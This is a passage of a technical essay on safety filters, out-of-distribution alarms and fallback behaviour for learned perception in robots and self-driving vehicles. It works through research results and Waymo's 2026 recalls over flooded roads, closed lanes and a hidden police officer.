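The guarantee depends entirely on ε. Dean and colleagues allow ε to vary with the measurement, but it has to be correct for each one. As a simple model of how training data determine the error, they use

error ≤ Lr + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples whose true state lies within r of the current state. The constant L describes how quickly the answer can change between neighbouring states, and σ describes the noise in the labels. If Lr is 1 m and σ is 3 m, nine examples give a bound of 2 m and 36 give 1.5 m. The engineer can use this to collect more data in states where the controller tolerates little error.

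For the vehicle, N is the number of images taken at similar distances, whatever they show. If 10,000 images of cars at about 25 m give a bound of 1.03 m, the formula gives the same bound for an overturned caravan at 25 m. The bound doesn't depend on what the images show because the theory assumes that one fixed function maps the state to the measurement, and that every measurement contains enough information to recover the state. Thick fog or a new kind of object changes that function. The learned model's error can then be far larger than the bound, and the filter continues to enforce a condition that no longer protects the vehicle.

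### A margin that grows with uncertainty

Yun and Azizan keep the measurement-robust condition but replace the bound with a margin that grows with epistemic uncertainty. They call the result an Adaptive-To-OoD-Measurement Control Barrier Function (ATOM-CBF). For the simulated racing car, the state is the distance to an obstacle and its bearing, the angle between the car's heading and the obstacle.

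Calibration uses 40,000 familiar laser scans with known distances and bearings. For each scan, the uncertainty method gives a score. Yun and Azizan discard scans whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves 34,076 for SCOD, the method based on the curvature of the training loss. Among these they find the largest ratio of error to score, separately for distance and bearing. The ratios for SCOD are φ_d = 0.0369 and φ_θ = 0.0178. For a new scan with score s, the margin is

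ε = s·√(φ_d² + φ_θ²) = 0.041s.

The average score on familiar obstacles is 4.28, which gives a margin of 0.18. On unfamiliar obstacles the average score is about 2.5 times as high, so the margin rises to about 0.44.

The barrier function for the car is h = |θ| − arcsin(r/d), where θ is the bearing and r is the radius of a circle around the obstacle. It is positive when the car is not pointing at any part of that circle. The filter chooses speed and turning rate by solving

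minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖² + 100δ² subject to A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_h + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −γh(x̂) − δ,

where δ is the slack variable. The planned action drives the car straight towards a goal behind the obstacle, so the filter has to intervene in every run.

The next table shows results from 1,000 simulated runs per filter with square, triangular and star-shaped obstacles, after training on small round ones. The coverage rows count individual time steps.

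| | Plain filter | ATOM-CBF with SCOD | ATOM-CBF with ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage of distance | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |
| Coverage of bearing | – | 54.4% | 99.99% |
| AUROC of the score | – | 0.956 | 0.997 |

With SCOD, the car avoided all collisions and got stuck less often than with the plain filter. For the four-legged robot in imitation fog, both versions of ATOM-CBF reduced the collision rate from 97% to 0%. However, that robot had no goal to reach, so one that stood still would also have had no collisions.

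Yun and Azizan compared their method with a filter that had no margin. They did not test the measurement-robust filter with a fixed margin, such as 0.44. The experiments therefore show that a margin prevents collisions here, but not how much of the benefit comes from adapting it to each scan.

### The calibration scans left out

The results with SCOD depend heavily on which calibration scans Yun and Azizan discard. They repeated the 1,000 runs while keeping scans with scores further from the mean:

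| Scores kept, in standard deviations from the mean | Distance ratio φ_d | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Coverage of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 | 0.0369 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 20.6% |
| Within 2 | 0.0396 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 24.5% |
| Within 4 | 0.0396 | 90.3% | 9.7% | 26.8% |
| Within 5 (in effect, all) | 0.0857 | 28.3% | 71.7% | 57.3% |

No run ended in a collision at any setting. Keeping all the scans more than doubled the distance ratio, and the car got stuck in most runs.

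Yun and Azizan discard as outliers these scans, which have very low uncertainty scores but noticeable errors. This makes the filter usable, but such scans are the kind that could cause an accident. For the worst discarded scan, the distance error was 2.3 times what one would predict from its score based on the remaining scans. The engineer would do better to find out what the outliers have in common before removing them.

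Discarding unusual scores also doesn't remove every confident mistake. The ensemble's spread is normal in the frames where the vehicle's nose dips, so those frames stay in the calibration set. Because the method uses the largest ratio, it takes only one such frame, instead of five, to raise an ordinary frame's bound to 37.5 m. At a reported 40 m, the vehicle could then drive at only about 3 m/s.

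### Zero collisions with ranges that were mostly wrong

With SCOD, the true distance was outside the predicted range in almost 80% of time steps, yet the car never collided. The measurement-robust guarantee holds only if the error stays within the margin, so it can't explain this result. Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the collision rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for these obstacles in this simulator. For the 100 trials with the four-legged robot, the corresponding limit is 3%.

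A likely explanation is that the car avoids the obstacle by steering, which depends little on the exact distance. An obstacle with a radius of 1.2 m extends 13.9° to either side of its centre at a distance of 5 m, and 11.5° at 6 m, so a distance error of 1 m changes h by only 2.4°. The filter also received the true radius of the obstacle, which a vehicle facing an unknown object wouldn't have.

A vehicle that can only brake has no such protection, because every metre of error in the distance reduces h by a metre. If its range failed to contain the true distance in 80% of frames, it could easily hit the obstacle. The same coverage can be harmless for one task and dangerous for another, so the builder has to test the controller on the task it will perform.

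### How the better detector made the worse controller

The ensemble had a higher AUROC than SCOD, but the car that used it got stuck in two thirds of runs. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, but the controller also uses its size.

With the published settings, this leads to deadlock. On familiar scans, the ensemble's average margin is about 0.20, close to SCOD's 0.18. On unfamiliar ones, its scores are often at least ten times as high, which gives a margin of 2 or more. With the car's constants, L_A = 0 and L_h = γ = 4, standing still meets the condition only if h is at least ε. For SCOD's margin of 0.44, the car has to point about 25° past the edge of the obstacle. For a margin of 2, it has to point about 115° past the edge, facing away from both the obstacle and the goal behind it. The penalty on actions also cancels about 80% of the effect of turning, since L_B is 0.4. The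 filter can therefore seldom find an action that meets the condition, and the slack variable lets it compromise between small actions and the planned one.

Part of the difference may arise because the ensemble score in these tests is the variance of the members' predictions, whereas errors grow in proportion to a standard deviation. Taking the square root of the score would have left the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but it would have reduced a tenfold increase in the score to a 3.2-fold one. Yun and Azizan did not test this, so it is unclear how many of the deadlocks it would have prevented.

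The choice between standard deviation and variance would matter even more for the vehicle. The estimates from its five ensemble members have a standard deviation of 0.2 m for a parked car and 5.8 m for an overturned caravan. If calibration gives the car a bound of 0.48 m, the caravan's bound would be about 14 m if bounds scale in proportion to the standard deviation, but about 400 m if they scale with the variance. With a 400 m bound, the vehicle would have to stop as soon as the caravan came into view.

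The margin also combines metres and radians in a single number, so uncertainty in the distance makes the filter require a wider angle. An engineer can avoid this by bounding distance and bearing separately and working out how each affects h. This is easy for the braking vehicle, because only the distance is uncertain.

### Steering away from what the model does not know

ATOM-CBF reacts to measurements that are already unfamiliar. Another approach is to avoid actions that would lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) presents an early version, which learns from safe demonstrations and adjusts any controller's actions to keep the robot close to those demonstrations.

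Later versions rely on a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. The controller can then test actions in the model before the robot takes them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such a model to build a latent safety filter. The filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or toppling objects, failures that are hard to describe with a formula for h.

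The filter learns from examples a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z is a failure. It then computes a value V(z), the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it does its best from now on:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state. If V is negative, a failure is unavoidable even if nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a vehicle that is 30 m from an obstacle at 18 m/s hasn't hit anything, but it needs 36 m to stop. At each step, the filter checks V for the state that the planned action would lead to. If V is too low, a learned safety policy takes over.

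The weakness is that V is computed from futures the model predicts, and those predictions can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain forbidden region. When given actions that would drive the car into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction treats a dangerous action as safe.

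Their remedy is to count an unpredictable result as a failure. They train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the networks disagree. The measure is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones, similar to the mutual information for classifiers. If u is this disagreement and ε is now a threshold for it, the new margin is

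min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

with κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the model predicts a failure or if the networks disagree too much. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer escape into familiar territory.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on whole trajectories. In the car tests, at least 95% of new trajectories from familiar situations should have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter recognises any unfamiliar situation, because calibration uses only familiar data.

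### What the latent filters achieved

Seo and colleagues began with a simulated car for which they could calculate the correct value of every state. The training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden region. Their filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) of 94%. A method that judged only the predicted latent state, without the action that led to it, reached 77%. The world model tends to map unfamiliar situations to familiar-looking latent states, which resembles feature collapse.

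Raising the threshold by 0.3 made the filter classify 56% of unsafe states as safe, up from 5%.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. The filter without uncertainty classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while the one with uncertainty misclassified 5%. Adding uncertainty raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82% across 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car was heading for the obstacle. Across all of the roughly 10,000 starting positions, the filters were about equal, at 98% and 97%. With 500 or more random trajectories in the training data, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 97%. Including uncertainty therefore helps most when failure data are scarce.

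A simulated robot arm then had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The next table gives the results of 1,000 runs per method. "Stalled" means the robot ran out of time without succeeding or failing.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent filter trained only on successes, with every failure treated as unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% |
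| Latent filter with plain variance of the ensemble's predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Latent filter with Seo and colleagues' measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues write that their method had the lowest failure rate, but the variant with plain variance had a failure rate two percentage points lower. Chance could explain that difference in 1,000 runs, but not the difference in stalling rates, 28% against 8%. As with the racing car, the two uncertainty measures gave similar protection but very different amounts of unnecessary caution.

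The last test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. The researchers trained the model on 720 trajectories, 90 of which were failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had made the tower collapse and let the filters intervene. The tower collapsed in 82% of replays with the older filter and in 8% with the new one. The blocks were arranged as in training, apart from small variations, so the test provides little evidence of how the filters would perform on towers arranged differently.

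Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. The value function is a learned approximation, and the world model can be wrong about familiar situations. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unexpected disturbance or visual distraction appears. Yun and Azizan object that such methods fail when the robot can't avoid unfamiliar measurements or reacts too late.

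This objection is serious for the vehicle, because an overturned caravan appears on the road whatever the controller does. A latent filter can help with situations the vehicle would cause itself, such as swerving onto a verge or following a truck so closely that it fills the image. An adaptive margin deals with the caravan, provided the uncertainty rises. A builder could use both, because they address different sources of unfamiliar images.

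### Caution without deadlock

How a filter intervenes also affects how much it disrupts the task. The latent filters above leave the planned action unchanged until V falls below a threshold, then hand control to the safety policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) argue that this abrupt switching can undermine the task controller's performance, and they propose smoother filtering. A control barrier function is designed to change the action gradually. For example, the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² at 47 m and at 4 m/s² at 40 m.

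Smooth braking doesn't prevent deadlock if the bound remains large. Suppose the bound for an unfamiliar object is 15 m at every distance. The vehicle slows down and stops when the reported distance is 15 m, since the object might be right in front of it. Once the vehicle has stopped, the camera records nearly the same image ten times a second, so the uncertainty and the bound stay the same. Stopping is correct if the object is a caravan blocking the lane, but if it is a plastic bag or an odd patch of road, the vehicle waits for no reason.

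The outcome is different if the error shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. If the bound is three eighths of the reported distance, it is still 15 m either way at 40 m, and the highest safe speed is still 14.6 m/s. But at 16 m the bound is only 6 m, and the vehicle can approach at 8.4 m/s. If it keeps 4 m in reserve beyond the bound, it stops at a reported 6.4 m, where the camera has a much closer view of the object. An engineer can find out which pattern applies by plotting error and uncertainty against distance for each recorded approach, including approaches to kinds of object missing from the training data.

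## Setting alarms, fallback actions and operating limits

A margin that grows with uncertainty slows the vehicle gradually. But when the margin leaves no room to drive, or the image is so unfamiliar that the margin itself may be wrong, the vehicle needs a fallback, such as a stop. The usual trigger for the fallback is an OOD score above a threshold. Benchmark results are a poor guide to setting that threshold, because at 10 images a second the detector has 36,000 chances an hour to raise a false alarm.

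### How often the alarm is wrong

The benchmark figure FPR@95 is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. On the vehicle, the other 5% would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the threshold can reject only one in 36,000 ordinary images.

Limiting false alarms to one an hour means missing many more unfamiliar images. Suppose the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar images follow Gaussian distributions with means of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.98, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images catches 91% of unfamiliar ones. The threshold that allows one false alarm an hour catches only 15%. An engineer checking that false alarm rate would also need about ten hours of ordinary driving to observe ten false alarms.

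Most alarms are false even with a fairly good detector, because out-of-distribution (OOD) images are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is OOD, and the detector flags 90% of OOD images and 1% of ordinary ones. Among a million images, it flags 90 of the 100 OOD images and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about one ordinary image in 11,000.

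Even when only 0.9% of alarms are correct, stopping for them is worthwhile if ignoring an OOD image does, on average, more than 111 times as much harm as a needless stop. But the vehicle would brake needlessly 360 times an hour, and each of those stops could cause a rear-end collision. The builder can reduce the harm from false alarms by using two thresholds. Above the lower one, the vehicle slows from 18 to 15 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance from 36 to about 26 m. It stops only above the higher threshold.

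### Waiting for more images

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only after three flagged images in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per image would produce three in a row about once every 28 hours.

But a low sun or an odd road surface lasts for many images. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another on the next image. The 360 flagged images an hour then form about 72 runs, 46 of which last for at least three images. Waiting for three flagged images in a row therefore reduces the number of false alarms by about a third, not by a factor of 10,000.

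Unfamiliar images also cluster. A caravan that stays in view for 4 s appears in 40 images, so a rate of one OOD image in 10,000 could mean one such object every 11 hours, during which the detector would flag about 4,000 ordinary images. A detection rate of 90% per image could mean that the detector flags nine out of ten caravans in every image they appear in and never flags the tenth, in which case waiting for more images doesn't help.

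The vehicle keeps moving during the delay, and up to 0.3 s can pass between the moment an object comes into view and the third image of it. At 25 m/s, the vehicle travels 7.5 m in that time. At 18 m/s it travels 5.4 m, which is more than the 4 m margin it normally has when it stops.

A robot should tolerate sporadic errors and react to consistent ones, but Sinha and colleagues regard the question of how many missed detections in a row lead to a failure as open. For the braking vehicle, the number depends on the distance. At 18 m/s and 60 m from an obstacle, it has 24 m more than it needs to stop, enough for 13 further images. At 40 m it has 4 m to spare, enough for two. A fixed rule of three images would therefore react sooner than necessary at 60 m and too late at 40 m. The rule could instead depend on the distance, provided that the distance comes from a source other than the camera being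 monitored.

### Judging the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should assess the competence of the whole system, because an alarm about an image matters only through its effect on what the robot does. A drone is in little danger if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but it could crash if it misses a nearby tree. They want monitors that use every sensor on board, not only the network's inputs, to predict such consequences before a failure occurs. For the vehicle, this could mean comparing the distance estimated from the camera with a radar reading.

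Engineers usually train a network on shuffled images from many trips in all kinds of weather, but a vehicle may meet only one kind of weather on a given trip. A network with a small average error may therefore fail throughout a trip in snow. A robot can sometimes avoid such conditions, which makes monitoring simpler and reduces the need for fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data.

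The slowest timescale they consider is the cycle of collecting data, retraining and redeploying. Vehicles cannot store everything they record, and saving only the recordings of accidents isn't enough, because a reliable system has few accidents even if its components often err. Alarms can also help select which images to keep. A threshold that flags 1,800 images an hour is useless for braking, but it may be a reasonable way to choose the 5% worth storing.

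Sinha and colleagues consider provable safety virtually unattainable for systems with learned components without restrictive assumptions, because designers can't list everything in the surroundings that affects those components. In 2022 they wrote that connecting monitors to fallbacks in a way an engineer can certify was a broadly understudied problem.

### Keeping a stop within reach

A fallback is useless if the alarm comes when it is no longer possible, so the vehicle has to limit its speed before there is any alarm. If the alarm can be late by τ seconds, the vehicle must at all times keep to

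(0.5 + τ)v + v²/12 ≤ c,

where c is the length of road ahead that it knows to be clear. With 40 m of clear road and no alarm delay, the highest safe speed is 19.1 m/s. A delay of 0.3 s lowers it to 17.6 m/s.

The camera alone cannot supply c. If it places a caravan at 40 m when the caravan is really at 25 m, c contains the same error that the alarm should catch. Sinha and colleagues note that fallbacks may need redundancy or other sources of information, such as a second sensor. The range of that sensor limits the speed. If it can confirm only 20 m of clear road, and the alarm can be 0.3 s late, the vehicle has to stay below 11.4 m/s, or 41 km/h. The second sensor must also fail for different reasons than the camera. A laser scanner may not meet this requirement in heavy rain, which can impair both sensors.

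Stopping can create new dangers. A vehicle that brakes in its lane on a fast road may be hit from behind. To pull over instead, it has to find the edge of the road, possibly with the camera that has just failed. In Sinha and colleagues' example, a drone whose object detection has become dangerously inaccurate should land or continue in a degraded but safe state. Someone still has to make sure it won't land on a busy road.

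A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may be a problem when a whole fleet uses it. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, as IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* recounts. In a filing to California's utilities commission, the robotaxi company Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the peak of the outage, or at least 53 hours of standing still in total. More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the others. If the cause of an alarm affects a whole district, the builder can't assume that the vehicles will stop one at a time.

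A person can help decide what to do next. Waymo (2024) says its vehicles can ask a human agent about an unusual situation, while the vehicle stays in control and doesn't rely on the agent's answer alone. This suits a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped. If the agent took 10 s to answer, a vehicle moving at 18 m/s would travel 180 m in that time, so human help cannot replace the automatic stop.

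### Fallbacks in research robots

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, built an early system that combined a monitor with a fallback. Their robot steered by a learned network in familiar surroundings. A second network compressed and rebuilt each camera image, a principle Pohland and Tomlin later used for their score. If the rebuilt image differed too much from the original, the robot returned to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on the learned predictions. The robot drove about 50% faster in familiar kinds of surroundings than with the cautious behaviour alone, and it could drive slowly in unfamiliar ones and collect new training data.

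With this design, a false alarm only reduces speed, but a missed alarm is as dangerous as before. If the second network rebuilds an unfamiliar image well, no alarm is raised and the first network keeps control.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) addressed the certification problem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Their controller uses the perception system's estimates to pursue the task, but it takes a step only if a fallback plan that does not use perception would still be possible afterwards. For example, a vehicle stays behind a truck if moving into the opposite lane to overtake would leave it with no way to stop safely without the camera.

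They also calibrated the monitor with conformal prediction, so that it detects with a stated probability when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. On a simulated taxiing aircraft, calibration took far fewer samples from a new environment than retraining the perception network would have. Because it still needs some samples, the guarantee helps a builder who can collect data in a new city before starting a service there, but not a vehicle that encounters something for the first time, such as an overturned caravan.

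*Out-of-Distribution Runtime Adaptation with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies a similar idea to pedestrians. An ensemble predicts where a pedestrian will walk, and the monitor measures the spread of the predictions in the direction where they disagree most. If the spread is too large, the controller stops relying on the predictions and plans for the pedestrian's worst possible move. For example, the braking vehicle needs 3.5 s to stop from 18 m/s. If a pedestrian can move at 2 m/s, they could be anywhere within 7 m of their starting point by then, so the vehicle has to avoid that whole circle.

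As in Seo and colleagues' filter, conformal calibration here limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed alarms. At 10 predictions a second, even a guaranteed false alarm rate of 1% per prediction would allow 360 false alarms an hour. But when the alarm goes off, the worst-case assumption is valid even if nobody knows why the pedestrian is behaving strangely.

### Language models as monitors

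Some situations are strange even though every object in them is familiar. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a truck carrying traffic lights and a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. A vehicle might brake for either, but an OOD score may not flag either scene because the training images contain plenty of trucks, traffic lights and stop signs. Elhafsi and colleagues described the objects in a scene in writing and asked a language model whether anything in the description might cause the vehicle to behave wrongly.

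The description can contain only what the perception system has detected. If the network mistakes a grey mattress for road, the mattress doesn't appear in the text, so the language model has no basis for raising an alarm. This kind of monitor can therefore supplement a score for unfamiliar pixels but can't replace it.

Its other weakness is delay. If the answer takes 2 s, a vehicle moving at 18 m/s travels 36 m while waiting and needs another 36 m to stop. With 40 m of clear road, a vehicle that waits for the answer before braking can drive at no more than 11.6 m/s. The builder has to calculate this limit from the slowest response time, not the average, and decide what the vehicle does if no answer comes.

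In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the response to anomalies between a fast classifier and a slower model. The classifier compares a language model's internal representation of the scene with representations of ordinary scenes, without generating text. If the scene is unusual, the slower model reasons about it and chooses a fallback, such as landing a drone or holding its position. Meanwhile, the controller takes only steps that keep several fallbacks possible. They found that the classifier detected anomalies better than asking a generative model directly, even when the classifier used a fairly small language model. The slower model can still choose the wrong fallback, so every fallback the controller keeps available has to be safe in itself.

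### Detecting the water and driving on

Robotaxi companies have to solve these problems on public roads, and their recalls in 2026 show several ways the chain from perception to action can fail. These recalls usually don't require a workshop visit, because the company owns the vehicles and can change their software and maps remotely.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the vehicle detected potentially untraversable water and continued at reduced speed (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). It described the defect by saying that on faster roads its vehicles "may slow but not stop". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April.

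The system had already detected the hazard but failed to respond to it, so even a perfect OOD detector for flooded roads would not have prevented this. The speed limit is 40 mph (17.9 m/s), almost the speed of the example vehicle, which would need 36 m to stop. Waymo's account doesn't include the distance at which its vehicle detected the water, so it is unclear how much room it had to stop.

Slowing down is sensible if a closer view resolves the uncertainty, as it may with a plastic bag. But the surface of water can hide its depth from any distance. With a hazard like that, a controller that slows in proportion to its uncertainty may drive the vehicle slowly into danger. The builder has to specify when the vehicle should stop because the uncertainty isn't shrinking.

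### Restricting where the vehicle drives

On the day of the incident, Waymo added weather controls and changed its vehicles' maps to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooded high-speed roads. This remedy did not depend on better perception. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA listed these measures as an interim remedy and said the final one was still under development. In a statement printed by IBTimes UK, Waymo said it had "identified an area of improvement" and was limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur.

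These measures narrow the operational design domain (ODD) and replace a hard question about an image with an easier one about the weather. For example, a vehicle doesn't have to judge the depth of water if a rain warning keeps it away from low-lying roads. An ODD can also have legal force. In California, Waymo operates within a domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

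Restrictions work best when the danger depends on something the operator can measure or look up, such as rain, darkness or planned roadworks. They are less useful against hazards like an overturned caravan, which can appear on any road in any weather. The operator also has to allow for conditions that change during a trip. If heavy rain starts while a vehicle is on a road that is off limits in heavy rain, the vehicle still needs a safe way to leave or stop.

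### Closed lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and repeatedly restricted this service after its vehicles entered closed lanes. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the later ones, based on the documents for recall 26E086.

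| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Freeway restrictions until operational changes were in place |
| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New restrictions, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and new software in June |
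| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | A narrower scope of operation from 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more | A Californian freeway ban, a national halt and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo says that in the May events the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The filing does not give the number of vehicles affected by each cause. A vehicle that doesn't recognise the zone needs better perception, while one that recognises it and still drives in needs a different ranking of hazards. A fallback can also cause the second error if it makes the vehicle swerve away from one hazard towards another.

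The June software addressed both causes. It was also meant to slow the vehicle when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, a graded response to uncertainty like one triggered by the lower of two alarm thresholds. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to allow more remote assistance after a vehicle has entered one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. But a vehicle can only slow down for a possible construction zone if it detects that it may be in one. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall, attributes the eight incidents of October and early November to vehicles that did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

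According to the same report, Waymo narrowed the scope of operation on 6 November to keep vehicles away from closed lanes. The next three incidents happened three days later, and Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. Restrictions on known closures can't keep vehicles out of closures missing from the data, and roadworks can start or move at short notice.

The incidents also came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so they can't be treated as independent trials, just as successive camera images can't. If one vehicle enters a closed lane, the operator can prevent repeats by closing that stretch of road to all the others within minutes, provided that a person or an automated system detects the first mistake.

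California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV cited incidents in construction zones and a vehicle that tried to pass police cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers adds that this vehicle briefly drove onto the shoulder. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems, including that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo told CBS News that it was working with the state to resume freeway service and would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

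After the June recall, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* questioned how Waymo validates its rapid corrections and asked why it hadn't treated them as recalls from the start. Incidents continued in the autumn after the new software and again after the restriction of 6 November, which strengthens his criticism. A Waymo spokesperson, by contrast, called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

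Smoke can also make recognition difficult. In *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, Campbell (2026) reported in July on the recall by Amazon's robotaxi company, shortly after NHTSA called on the industry to improve how vehicles respond in emergencies. Like rain on the lens, smoke can combine both kinds of uncertainty, because it hides part of the scene and is probably rare in the training data.

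### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One of them, numbered 26E087, followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, and that crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the robotaxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's explanation that the system did not fully maintain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed a software update for the problem on 6 November.

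A monitor that judges one image at a time could not have caught this error. The vehicle had recognised the signal and responded correctly, and an intersection without a visible officer is a familiar sight. The vehicle lacked a rule that an instruction to stop remains in force until someone withdraws it.

Similarly, after an alarm, the example vehicle should end its fallback only when it has seen that the lane is clear. Until then, it should treat the hidden part of the road as occupied. Suppose it brakes for an unfamiliar caravan, and a truck then blocks the camera's view for a second. The truck is familiar, so the OOD score falls below the threshold. If the fallback ended at that moment, the vehicle would accelerate towards an obstacle it had already detected.

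An earlier recall looks similar but may have had a different cause. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes proceed while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. If the signals remained in view, the vehicles did not need to remember them, and the failure was in how the vehicles responded. The remedy may not have worked. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

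### What the filings leave out

None of these public documents includes the uncertainty that the vehicles computed. The phrase "potentially untraversable" in the flood filing comes closest, but it could describe a classifier with a moderate probability, a wide range of possible depths or a fixed category for any standing water. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in both the flood filing and the June filing on construction zones. We therefore can't tell whether the perception system of a vehicle that drove into a closed lane was wrong with low computed uncertainty or had raised an alarm that the planner overruled. An engineer would need the logged scores, the thresholds and the planner's decisions to know which part to repair.

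The incidents also don't show that Waymo's vehicles are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo claims that they are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than humans, as Rivers notes, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn's 11 closed-lane incidents. It provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, it provided about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, with about one closed-lane incident per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must be higher, because many trips used only surface streets. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes, and its vehicles remained off the freeways.

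## Judging whether the evidence of safety is enough

An assessor who has to approve the vehicle starts from its safety case, a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that the system meets its safety requirements. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, stress that a safety case needs approval before deployment and upkeep for as long as the system operates. For a vehicle that measures distance with a camera and a network, the argument has to support five claims:

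1. The builder has considered the unfamiliar conditions that the vehicle is likely to meet.
2. The monitor detects them often enough and early enough.
3. When the monitor misses one, the distance error stays within a stated limit.
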